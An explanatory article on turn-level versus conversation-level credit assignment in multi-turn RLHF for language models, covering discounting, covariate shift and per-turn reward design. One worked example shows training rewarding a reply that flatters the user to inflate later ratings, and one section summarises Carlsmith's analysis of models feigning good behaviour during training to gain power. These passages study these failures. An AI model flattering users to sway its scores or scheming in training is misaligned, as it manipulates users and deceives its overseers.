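# Turn-Level and Conversation-Level Credit Assignment in Multi-Turn Language Model Training

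## Turns, rewards and horizons

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each earlier action contributed to an outcome. It arises throughout reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical scores, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. In a dialogue assistant built on a large language model, the actions are replies, and a conversation may contain dozens of them before anyone can judge whether it went well. Developers can score a single reply, every reply, or the conversation as a whole. That choice, together with two others that often go unstated, determines how far ahead a reply's effects count in training.

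### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers commonly shape an assistant's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model on example requests and answers until it can follow instructions. Next they collect human preferences between alternative answers and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number for how good the response is. Finally the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third. Developers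 usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want and the language model can over-fit to it. The formulas below leave that penalty out.

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for these parts. The language model is the *policy*: a rule that gives a probability to each possible response in a given situation. The *reward* is the number that training assigns to what the policy did. When several rewards arrive one after another, their sum from a given point onwards is the *return*, and a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less:

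G₁ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At γ = 0 only the present reward counts, and at γ = 1 all present and future rewards count equally. Between these values, a reward counts for less the later it arrives. At γ = 0.5, for example, a reward that arrives four steps later counts for one sixteenth of its value.

The *Q-value* of a response is the expected return after giving that response in a particular situation. The response's *advantage* is its Q-value minus the return expected from the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the change grows with the size of the advantage. Even a response with a high reward can therefore become less likely, for example if it earns 0.7 on a prompt where the policy averages 0.8.

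Two algorithms common in the literature compute the advantage differently. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return. It computes the advantage from the gap between that prediction and the rewards that follow. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples several responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO needs no critic, which saves substantial resources because the critic is typically as large as the policy, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

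### A conversation as a decision process

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes an environment that presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, produces a reward and ends the episode without any further turns. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because each choice earns one reward and doesn't affect what comes next.

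A *turn* is a user message or tool output together with the complete assistant response to it, and a *conversation* is the whole sequence of turns. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, models a conversation as a process in which each response changes the probabilities of what the user will say next. The objective is the sum of the scores over all turns, so the value of a reply depends on both its own quality and the turns it leads to.

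The standard way to describe such problems in reinforcement learning is as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to another. Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*, model a sales conversation this way. A customer writes to a business, and a model suggests messages for the business to send. The state is the history up to the customer's latest message, and the action is a whole suggested message. The next state depends on whether the business sends, edits or discards the suggestion, and on how the customer replies. The reward is 1 when the customer commits to the desired outcome, such as a purchase, and 0 otherwise. The process ends when the customer commits or when either side stops writing.

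The conversation history does not contain the full state, because the user's goals, patience and mood are visible only through what they wrote. For this reason, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, treats multi-turn work as a *partially observable* decision process.

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, so the same activity can also be described at the token level. In Zhang's account, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives after the last token. Planning at this level means making choices within a reply, such as whether to open with a definition or which step of a proof to attempt. *ATPO* (2026), a training method for medical dialogue, uses both levels, treating each full response as a "macro-action" in the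 conversation and each token as a "micro-action" within that response.

A token-level process can look as far ahead as an utterance-level one. *ArCHer* (2024), an early method for multi-turn training, constructs a token-level process that spans a whole conversation, gives a reward at the end of each utterance, and is equivalent to the process in which each step is an utterance. However, the token-level process that ArCHer trains on covers a single utterance. Its only reward comes at the end, from a critic trained to estimate the value of whole utterances in the context of their conversation. Information about later turns reaches the tokens only through that reward.

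RLHF implementations usually set the discount factor γ to 1, as Lambert explains, so that the algorithm treats all the tokens of a response as parts of one action. That setting applies only to tokens within a reply, since the standard setup has no later turns. From here on, γ applies to turns.

### Three decisions

Standard RLHF makes three choices at once, and they are easy to mistake for one. It attaches the reward to one full response, passes no credit between turns, and draws its prompts from a dataset, so no response influences the next prompt. Lambert lists these separately, as reward granularity, horizon and state transition, in a comparison of RLHF with textbook reinforcement learning. A developer can change one without changing the others.

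Developers can measure reward at each turn or over a whole conversation. A *per-turn reward* gives a separate score to each assistant turn in a conversation that the policy itself takes part in. A *conversation-level reward* gives one score to the finished conversation, based on, for example, the purchase in the sales example or a judge's rating of the whole transcript.

The *horizon* is how many turns ahead consequences can still change the update that a response receives. A developer who scores all ten turns of a conversation can still choose the horizon, updating the third reply on the third score alone or on the discounted sum of the third to the tenth. A conversation-level score leaves less freedom. At γ = 0, a score that arrives at the end would train only the final reply, so credit has to reach the earlier replies too, and the difficulty is dividing it among them. The simplest method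 gives every action in the conversation the same credit. Zhang points out that, over a long task, this gives one wrong tool call at turn 3 the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

Training methods also differ in where the conversation histories come from. In *per-response training*, the developer takes them from recorded conversations. The policy writes one reply to a history, receives a score, and moves on to an unrelated history. If the recording continues, the user's next message answers the old reply, not the new one. Alternatively, the policy can converse with people or with a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user, so that its own replies determine what it reads next. Li and colleagues make the same distinction for benchmarks, between static tests on fixed transcripts and interactive tests, in which a clarifying question may bring out a missing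 requirement or a debugging suggestion may trigger new compiler output.

The sales system shows that these decisions can be combined freely. Jiang and colleagues propose to collect conversations under the current policy, fit a model of the Q-value to the outcomes that followed each suggestion, and then run ordinary single-response PPO on the collected histories with the predicted Q-value as the reward. Each update concerns one response to a fixed history, but the horizon is the rest of the conversation because the Q-value predicts the conversation's outcome. Conversely, a policy can hold live conversations in which its replies affect everything that follows, while each update depends only on that turn's score. Knowing that a model was trained "on multi-turn conversations" therefore tells us very little about its horizon.

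### Two replies to the same message

Suppose that a user opens a conversation and the policy is equally likely to give either of two replies. Reply A earns a reward of 0.7 now, and the second turn then earns 0.4 on average. Reply B earns only 0.5 now, but the second turn after it earns 0.9 on average. The conversation ends after the second turn. The return of each reply depends on γ:

| γ | Reply A: 0.7 + 0.4γ | Reply B: 0.5 + 0.9γ | Higher return |
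|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.68 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | tie |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.13 | B |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.40 | B |

A has the higher reward on the first turn, but B has the higher total, 1.4 against 1.1. B's reward is 0.2 lower on the first turn and 0.5 higher on the second, so B has the higher discounted return when γ exceeds 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4.

At γ = 0 the policy's average return on this message is 0.6, so A has an advantage of +0.1 and B of −0.1, and training makes A more common. At γ = 1 the average is 1.25, so A has an advantage of −0.15 and B of +0.15, and training makes B more common. The user, the replies and the scores are the same in both cases, so the reversal comes entirely from γ, which controls how much credit passes back to earlier turns.

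In longer conversations, B can overtake A at a lower γ. If B's lead of 0.5 recurred on every later turn of a very long conversation, the threshold would be about 0.29 instead of 0.4.

The other two decisions also affect the example. A conversation-level reward equal to the total would favour B without anyone scoring the turns separately. If the opening message came from a recorded conversation and training stopped after the policy's one reply, there would be no second turn to score. The second-turn rewards of 0.4 and 0.9 would then be missing from the data, and a developer who wanted to count them would have to estimate them.

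The numbers fit at least two quite different replies for B. If the user has asked for help with a job application, B could be a clarifying question about which job. The user finds the delay mildly annoying and rates it 0.5, but the question helps, and the next reply is a letter that suits the post and gets 0.9. A, a competent generic letter, leads to a second turn spent on repairs. B could also be a thinner answer with a warm remark about how impressive the user's career has been. The user notices that the answer is thin and rates it 0.5, but the compliment makes the user rate more generously, and the next letter gets 0.9 although it is quite ordinary.

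The arithmetic is the same under both readings, so any method that works from the rewards alone will reinforce the question and the flattery equally when γ is above 0.4 and discourage them equally when it is below. Lowering γ removes the incentive to flatter the user, but also the incentive to ask a useful question. To separate the two, a developer needs information that these scores do not contain, such as a judgment of what the reply did to the user, or a score from someone the conversation could not influence. The second reading arises only if the earlier reply can sway whoever or whatever supplies the later rewards.

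### Which stretch of time counts as an episode

In reinforcement learning, an *episode* is a stretch of behaviour that ends in a reset, but the term is ambiguous in a way that matters for dialogue. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, which examines whether models might feign good behaviour during training to gain power, separates two meanings. The *intuitive episode* is the natural-seeming unit that designers choose to call an episode, usually because they give reward at the end of it, such as a game for a chess program or an interaction with a user for a chatbot. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action in which training directly pressures the model to care about the action's consequences. A model could ignore later consequences without training pushing it to stop.

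In the example, designers might well call the two-turn conversation the episode. If they train at γ = 0, the update to the first reply does not include the second turn's reward, so judged by that formula alone, the incentivized episode is a single turn. Training in which the update to a response depends only on that turn's own reward is *myopic training*. At γ = 1, the incentivized episode would cover both turns, matching the designers' definition.

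Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode includes only consequences that have actually occurred and then influenced the update, so predictions do not extend the episode. For example, a developer might ask an overseer to judge, before the user has answered, how useful a reply will prove later. This *approval reward* could score the clarifying question at 0.9 on the first turn, and B would win even at γ = 0, but the incentivized episode would still be one turn long.

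The definition also applies "myopic" to the pressure from training, not to the goals of the resulting model. Carlsmith imagines a model that is rewarded in training for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It could end up with the goal of collecting coins over all time, if that goal earns just as much reward within the ten minutes. A model trained myopically therefore may or may not look ahead.

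Designers also cannot infer the incentivized episode from the unit they call an episode, because the two differ in some training setups, including a few surprising ones. Carlsmith worries that his use of the word "episode" will falsely reassure readers on this point. He advises looking closely at the details of the particular training process and running experiments.

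## Rewarding one response to a fixed conversation history

Standard RLHF is per-response training, and one round of it has five steps:

1. The developer draws a history from a dataset. It can be a lone question or a long exchange, as long as it ends with a message that awaits a reply.
2. The policy writes one or more replies.
3. A reward model reads the history together with each reply and outputs a score.
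4. An algorithm such as PPO or GRPO converts the scores into advantages and updates the policy.
5. The developer discards the replies and draws another history. Nobody answers the replies, so the conversation never continues.

Many developers replace steps 3 and 4 with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to the same history, with a label that marks one of them as better. For a history s, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the policy π minimises

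loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|s) / π₀(y⁺|s)) − log(π(y⁻|s) / π₀(y⁻|s)) ] )

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting policy, used to keep π from drifting too far from it. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how sharply the loss changes with the gap in brackets. That gap is zero when training starts. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely under π than it was at the start and the rejected reply becomes less likely.

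The assistant's earlier replies are part of s, and the formula has no term for their probability. If the second reply in a recorded conversation helped the fourth succeed, training on the fourth gives the second no credit. The update may still change how the policy would write a second reply, but only as a side effect of using one network for every turn.

### Why the horizon ends with the reply

Per-response training maximises an average over histories and replies:

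E[ r(s, y) ], with s drawn from the dataset D and y from π(·|s)

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) stated this objective in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper whose method InstructGPT later followed. The policy chooses only y and does not affect which histories D supplies or how often, so the best reply to each history is the one with the highest r. The return is just r₁, since there are no later rewards for γ to discount.

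A single response can still involve a lot of planning, because training credits its opening sentence with the quality of the ending it led to. Replies in the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues were 24 tokens long. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, produces reasoning traces of up to 32,000 tokens, which is enough to draft an answer, find a fault in it and start again. The horizon still excludes whatever the user does after the final token.

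This method stops at one response partly for practical reasons. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, a reworked version of the paper on the sales system, that the policy can write a complete reply by itself, but someone else has to write the next message. Real users are rarely available during training, faithful simulated users are hard to build, and the most widely used RLHF tools target single-turn objectives.

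### What the first raters saw

Per-response training began with tasks without conversation. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue book excerpts in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. A labeller saw one input and four candidate outputs and picked the best. The researchers asked for a choice because people had struggled to give consistent numerical grades in early trials, and they offered four options so that labellers could judge more candidates for each input they read. Even so, the researchers themselves agreed on the best of four only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

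InstructGPT applied the method to requests from OpenAI's customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how a labeller ranked between four and nine responses to one prompt. The reward model learned from the pairwise comparisons within each ranking, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36. Chat made up only 8.4% of the customer prompts in that dataset. The labellers, about 40 contractors, had not written the prompts, so they had to infer what each customer wanted from the text alone.

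Anthropic collected the comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) during live conversations. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task. At each of the model's turns, they saw two candidate replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. For a separate harmlessness dataset, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply at each turn.

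Here the rater was also the user, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose. Each label still compared two replies to the same history, and the reward model learned from those labels. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Regressing the Relative Future* that the DPO paper later used this dataset by treating everything before the last reply as context and training only on the last reply. They call this the simplest way to turn a multi-turn task into a single-turn one.

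### Multi-turn data in current recipes

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe much the same treatment. For its preference stage, *EngGPT2* (2026) creates a separate sample for every assistant turn in a conversation. A conversation with five assistant replies gives five samples, each with the full history before the reply that the policy must regenerate. The policy therefore trains on every turn, but the fifth sample contains the four recorded replies even if the policy would now write different ones. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) applies DPO to voice assistants. It generates several spoken replies to each user turn and uses automatic scores for content, sound and style to select a better and a worse one. The loss treats the preceding turns as fixed.

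Other developers train only on the last reply in a conversation. The Allen Institute for AI added multi-turn DPO data to make Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, better at interaction. The two conversations in each pair differ only in the last reply. *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on reward models, notes that multi-turn preference datasets often have this form and argues that such pairs carry little information about anything that develops over several turns.

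In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) tested what multi-turn data contributes. They observe that open recipes consist mainly of single-turn data and that developers who add conversations have not studied the effect systematically. To build a synthetic conversation, they took an existing question, had GPT-4.1 write related or reworded user messages, and placed the original question last. They then measured how often a model's answer at the end of a conversation beat its own answer to the same question asked alone, with another model as judge. A score of 50% would mean that the extra context neither helped nor harmed. A version of Olmo 3 7B scored 35.0% after DPO on single-turn data and 41.2% when they added 10,000 synthetic conversations, while its scores on single-turn benchmarks barely changed. The training passed no credit between turns, and the user in these conversations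 never reacts to the assistant, because GPT-4.1 wrote each user message independently of the replies.

Developers who train with a reward model instead of DPO give the reward model the same kind of input. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a *generative* reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it scores. It reads the conversation history, the new user request and two candidate replies. It then scores each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and compares the two on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses this kind of reward model to compare every pair of replies that the policy writes to a prompt, and adds a bonus for concise replies that are good enough.

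The dataset description in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* lists the sources but not the share of multi-turn conversations. The description of DPO in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers how each pair is built, with one reasoning trace from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a far weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model, but does not mention multi-turn conversations. All of these developers publish at least part of their recipes, so their reports are weak evidence about companies that keep theirs private, including those behind the most popular assistants.

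### Covariate shift

A policy trained on recorded histories learns to continue another model's conversations, but in use it has to continue its own. This mismatch is a case of *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs differs between training and test but the right response to any particular input stays the same.

Suppose a policy earns 0.9 on average when the earlier replies in a history are sound, and 0.4 when one of them contains a mistake it should correct. If a strong model wrote the recorded histories and 95% of them are sound, the policy averages 0.875 in training. If only 60% are sound when the policy writes the earlier replies itself, it averages 0.70 in live conversation, even though its skill on each kind of history is the same. Training also gave it little practice on flawed histories, where it had the most to learn. Gao and colleagues suspect that this mismatch between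 recorded and live histories is why language models often fail to ask for missing information or correct their own mistakes.

Their experiments isolate the effect fairly well. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-it, an open model from Meta, for conversations of up to five turns. In one condition the histories came from a dataset, and the policy wrote new replies only to the last message. In the other, the policy first held the conversation itself, with a larger Llama model as the user, and then wrote alternative replies to the last message. Both conditions trained only the last reply, so the horizon was the same. The researchers repeated the comparison with three algorithms: DPO and two others called RLOO and REBEL. GPT-4 then compared the resulting conversations with those of the original model on 500 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of wins:

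| Algorithm | Source of histories | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | recorded | 48.4 | 42.6 | 44.3 |
| RLOO | policy's own | 46.2 | 46.2 | 48.0 |
| DPO | recorded | 56.2 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO | policy's own | 56.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL | recorded | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL | policy's own | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |

Training on the policy's own histories raised the average win rate by 2 to 4 points. At turn 1, where there are no earlier replies to cause a shift, it brought no clear gain and twice did worse. By turn 5 it was ahead with all three algorithms, as expected if the shift builds up over a conversation. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of the individual gaps could be noise, and the agreement between the algorithms is better evidence than any single gap.

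Another possible explanation is that the policy may have benefited from learning the simulated user's habits, since the same simulated user appeared in training and testing. A second experiment by Gao and colleagues removes most of this concern by taking the user's messages from a dataset in both conditions, so that only the assistant's earlier replies differ. On the dataset from the first experiment, using the policy's own histories still gave a gain of 3 points with both algorithms tested. On Anthropic's dataset, the gain was only about half a point. The shift therefore seems real but modest in conversations this short, and its size depends on the data. They designed REFUEL to remove this shift while also crediting earlier replies for later results.

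The mismatch is more extreme in Anthropic's harmlessness data. At each turn, crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two replies and the conversation continued from it, so late turns follow a history that a harmless assistant would rarely produce. Bai and colleagues believe that the difference between their two datasets made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommend that others who want a harmless model continue conversations mainly from the better reply.

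Tests on fixed histories can miss the problem altogether. In the benchmark of Graf and colleagues, a GPT-4 model wrote the assistant's earlier replies for every model under test. This makes the comparison fairer, but the benchmark then measures how well each model continues GPT-4's conversation. When a weaker model wrote those replies, the scores changed, although the ranking of the models mostly did not.

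The reward model also faces a shift, because the policy's replies move away from the ones that raters judged. Ziegler and colleagues encountered this when training a model to summarize Reddit posts, a task without conversation histories. They kept collecting judgments on the changing policy's summaries and retraining the reward model, and labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained with judgments of only the original model's outputs. The extra judgments made no difference on the style tasks. Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week and gave crowdworkers the new versions, so the reward model could learn from newer replies and histories.

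### What a rater's score already contains

In per-response training, the rater, a person or model, scores a reply before any user has reacted to it. The score can still reflect the expected reaction if the rater predicts it. In the earlier job applicant example, reply A earned more immediately and reply B led to a better second turn. A rater who considers only the reply prefers A, but one who also predicts the next turn and gives it a weight w prefers B once w exceeds 0.4, the same threshold as for the discount factor.

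However, a developer chooses γ, whereas nobody sets w, and it probably differs between raters. The weight also applies to what the rater expects, which may be wrong. If the rater expects B's second turn to earn only 0.6 instead of 0.9, B scores higher only when w is above 1, meaning the rater cares more about the next turn than the present one.

Raters can read the reply and tell a clarifying question from a compliment that makes the user's later ratings more generous, whereas a sum of later rewards does not separate the two. A rater who notices the compliment can mark it down, but one who likes compliments may mark it up.

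The rating instructions affect how much a judge has to forecast. The judge prompts in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) ask a language model whether a reply aids a dangerous or illegal act, and which of two Reddit answers readers are more likely to upvote. The upvote question only asks for a forecast of other people's behaviour, yet it produces a score for a single reply. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT at first judged whether an output was "potentially harmful", but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. OpenAI replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the text contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

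A ranking does not show which of these considerations produced it, so a developer cannot tell how much foresight a reward model has learned. A generative reward model at least outputs its reasoning, which a developer could check for mentions of the user's next step.

A rater's foresight is also limited by what they check. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, yet the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. A user would discover the fault on the first click, but per-response training scores the reply without continuing the conversation to that point. With approval rewards, the overseer's explicit task is to make this kind of forecast, whereas in ordinary RLHF it depends on how each rater understands the job.

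## Rewarding each turn of a live conversation

When the policy takes part in a live conversation, each of its replies gets a response, and the developer can score each assistant turn as the conversation unfolds. The horizon then depends on how the developer converts those scores into credit.

### Holding the conversation

With a user simulator on the other side, one round of training runs as follows:

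1. The developer picks a scenario, which tells the simulator whom to play and what that person wants.
2. The simulator and the policy write messages in turn until the conversation succeeds, fails or reaches a length limit.
3. A scorer gives each of the policy's replies a reward.
4. The developer runs the same scenario several times to get several conversations to compare.
5. The training algorithm turns the rewards into an advantage for each reply and updates the policy on all of them.

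In step 2, the policy conditions on its own earlier replies, which removes the covariate shift that comes from training on recorded histories. A simulator that behaves unlike real users can introduce a different mismatch.

*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses an elaborate version of this loop to test how well models support people in distress. A language model turned conversations held by a professional crowd team into scenarios, each with a personality, long-term memories, a crisis, and a threshold for how readily the person accepts comfort. The threshold matters because generic simulators tend to be too cooperative. Three language-model roles surround the model under test. One plays the user. A judge marks progress or regress in each exchange and cites the passage that supports each mark. A director uses those marks to decide whether to release one of the user's memories, change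 the pace or end the conversation. Separating these roles reduces the risk that one model both writes the user's reaction and grades it.

### Where the scores come from

The user can rate each reply, as in the job-application example, or a language model can act as judge. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, trained models to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia, so after the question the model receives search results instead of user messages. Their judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, reads the whole transcript and the correct answer. A turn with a search earns 0.1 for the right format or loses 0.2 for the wrong one, and earns 0.3 if the results help towards the answer. It also loses 0.1 for every search made so far, including its own. Most conversations have no known correct answer to give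 the judge.

Some scores need no judge because a short program can compute them. In another experiment, for example, Wei and colleagues gave 0.2 when a search command ran without an error and 0.5 when the correct answer appeared in the results.

A developer can also score the change that a turn brings about. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, gave a model extra reward after each exchange, based on how much the exchange improved the accuracy of its belief about which type of user it faced. The simulated users were students with different learning styles, or people with different ages, personalities and injuries who wanted exercise advice. The researchers added this reward because the main one came only at the end of the conversation and gave the early turns little guidance. In the job-application example, it would favour the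 clarifying question over the compliment on the first turn, since only the question reveals anything about the job.

### From scores to credit

Suppose the turns of a conversation earn r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. The developer can give reply t one of three kinds of credit:

- its own score, rₜ, for a horizon of one turn
- its return, Gₜ, for a horizon that reaches the end of the conversation
- a mixture, αGₜ + (1 − α)rₜ, with α between 0 and 1

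The mixture weights later turns differently from a lower γ. It equals rₜ + αγrₜ₊₁ + αγ²rₜ₊₂ + …, so α reduces all later scores by the same proportion. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, a score ten turns away has a weight of 0.30. A discount factor of 0.475 with no mixture gives the next turn the same weight, but the score ten turns away gets only 0.0006. A mixture can therefore favour the present turn and still have a long horizon.

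### Terminal, delayed and per-turn rewards

Wei and colleagues compared three ways to place rewards in a multi-turn task. A *terminal* reward scores only the final outcome. A *delayed* reward adds the intermediate scores to the outcome and pays the total at the end. *Per-turn* rewards pay each intermediate score when the model earns it. Suppose two searches earn 0.3 and 0.2 and a correct final answer earns 1. With γ = 1, the three formulations give:

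| Formulation | Reward at turns 1, 2 and 3 | Return from turn 1 | Return from turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed | 0, 0, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Per-turn | 0.3, 0.2, 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The delayed and per-turn formulations give any conversation the same total reward, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other. The terminal formulation has a different objective because it drops the intermediate scores.

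The last column shows where delayed and per-turn rewards differ. Under delayed rewards, the third reply's return includes 0.5 from the earlier searches. This is harmless if the algorithm subtracts a good baseline, because the earlier scores are part of the history. A perfect critic would predict them, and the advantage would be the same under both schemes. Real critics are imperfect, and GRPO, which has no critic, gives every turn of a conversation the same advantage.

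Wei and colleagues' variant of PPO, MT-PPO, attaches each intermediate score to the last token of its turn. They set γ to 1, so a reply's credit still includes all later rewards. Their variant of GRPO, MT-GRPO, compares replies to the same history, so it must sample several replies at every turn and continue from each. With G replies per turn and K turns, this takes G^(K − 1) conversations. They used 21 replies per turn, so a two-turn task needs 21 conversations, but a four-turn task would need 9,261. They tested MT-GRPO only on two turns, one search and one answer.

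On that task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba gave exactly the right answer 50.1% of the time after training with MT-GRPO and 33.5% of the time after GRPO with the delayed reward. With the terminal reward, GRPO brought accuracy down to 0%, below the untrained model's 4.7%, and the model stopped making successful searches. All three methods used the same number of conversations per question, and MT-GRPO and delayed-reward GRPO used the same kinds of score, so the gap between those two comes mainly from how they assign credit.

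For longer searches of up to four turns, Wei and colleagues used PPO and averaged accuracy over seven question sets. MT-PPO reached 44.7%, against 43.2% for PPO with the terminal reward and 42.9% with the delayed reward. These gaps are small, and the delayed-reward figures come from an earlier paper that scored intermediate turns by other rules, so the content of the reward differed as well as its timing. They also trained a version that treats each turn as a separate problem, and it did far worse than the versions that train on whole conversations.

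The third test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target and can't pull it back. According to the setup, all the methods used the same rewards: 10 for solving the puzzle, 1 for each box on a target, 0.5 for the right format and a penalty of 0.1 for each step that leaves the puzzle unsolved. After 300 training steps, MT-PPO solved 65.6% of the puzzles, PPO with the delayed reward 50.8%, and PPO with the terminal reward 38.3%. The delayed and per-turn rewards add up to the same total, so the 15-point gap between them is good evidence that giving the model each reward when it earns it helps it learn, at least over the three turns these games allowed.

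### Measuring progress as a distance

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies per-turn rewards to emotional support, where there is no correct answer and a reply may not help until several turns later. It turns EMPA into a training environment with 727 scenarios and uses EMPA's way of describing the user's state.

That description is a vector of three unmet needs. The *cognitive* need is for someone to understand the user's thinking, the *affective* need is for comfort and acceptance, and the *proactive* need is for encouragement that makes action feel possible. The judge estimates the three numbers before the conversation starts and adjusts them after each reply. At the target, all three are zero. The distance to it is

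φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

and the reward for a reply is the decrease in distance that it causes:

rₜ = φₜ₋₁ − φₜ

The researchers call this the *incremental distance reward*. It is larger when a reply reduces a greater need by the same amount. For example, if a user's cognitive, affective and proactive needs are 2, 6 and 3, their distance from zero is 7. A reply that cuts the affective need by one point earns 0.84, while one that cuts the cognitive need by one point earns 0.22.

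Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler design that bases each turn's reward on the distance itself, with a higher reward for a smaller distance. A poor reply to a user who is already doing well then scores better than an excellent reply to a user in despair. Training Qwen3-8B on immediate rewards raised its EMPA score from 13.3 to 18.2 with the absolute distance and to 38.5 with the decrease in distance.

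The "user's state" in this scheme is a running total of the judge's scores. In EMPA's published procedure, the judge scores each exchange after the model replies and before the simulated user writes again. Each score therefore reflects the progress the judge attributes to the reply, which makes it more like an approval reward than a measurement of the user's reaction. That reaction affects later scores through what the simulated user writes next and how well the policy can respond.

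### How the decreases add up

At γ = 1, the return from the start of a conversation with T turns is

(φ₀ − φ₁) + (φ₁ − φ₂) + … + (φₜ₌ₜ₋₁ − φ_T)

where the last bracket holds the distances before and after the final reply. Every intermediate distance appears once with a minus and once with a plus, so they all cancel:

G₁ = φ₀ − φ_T

Each reward covers a single turn, but the intermediate distances cancel when the rewards are summed, leaving the starting distance minus the final distance. The scenario fixes the starting distance, so the policy maximises its return by bringing the user as close to the target as possible by the end of the conversation. The same is true from any later turn, because the distance before a reply is already fixed when the policy writes it.

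Suppose a user starts at a distance of 10. In one conversation, the assistant asks about a painful argument, which raises the distance to 11, and its next reply lowers the distance to 4. In another, it offers reassurance twice, which lowers the distance to 8 and then to 7. The question scores lower than the first reassurance on its own turn (−1 against +2) but higher when both turns are summed (6 against 3). The question has the higher return for any γ above 0.5.

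MICA uses γ = 0.95, so the distances cancel only partially. Rearranging the sum shows that a reply's return equals the distance before it minus a weighted average of all the distances after it. In a 30-turn conversation, the final distance gets 23% of the weight in the first reply's return, and the other 29 distances share the rest. The policy still earns a higher return by ending well, especially if it helps early.

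### Potential-based shaping

Zhang, Sun and colleagues took the idea for their reward from *potential-based reward shaping*, a method for giving a learner extra guidance without changing its goal. The developer picks a function Φ, the potential, that estimates how promising each state is. Each move from a state s to a state s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward, a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

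Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the bonus lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. A wrong potential slows learning but does not change the best policy.

The guarantee holds only if the bonus uses the same γ as the return and the potential depends on the state alone. In tasks that end, the potential of the final state must also be zero, because otherwise part of the bonus doesn't cancel, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method for converting any reward into an action-dependent potential, which later work showed can change the best policy.

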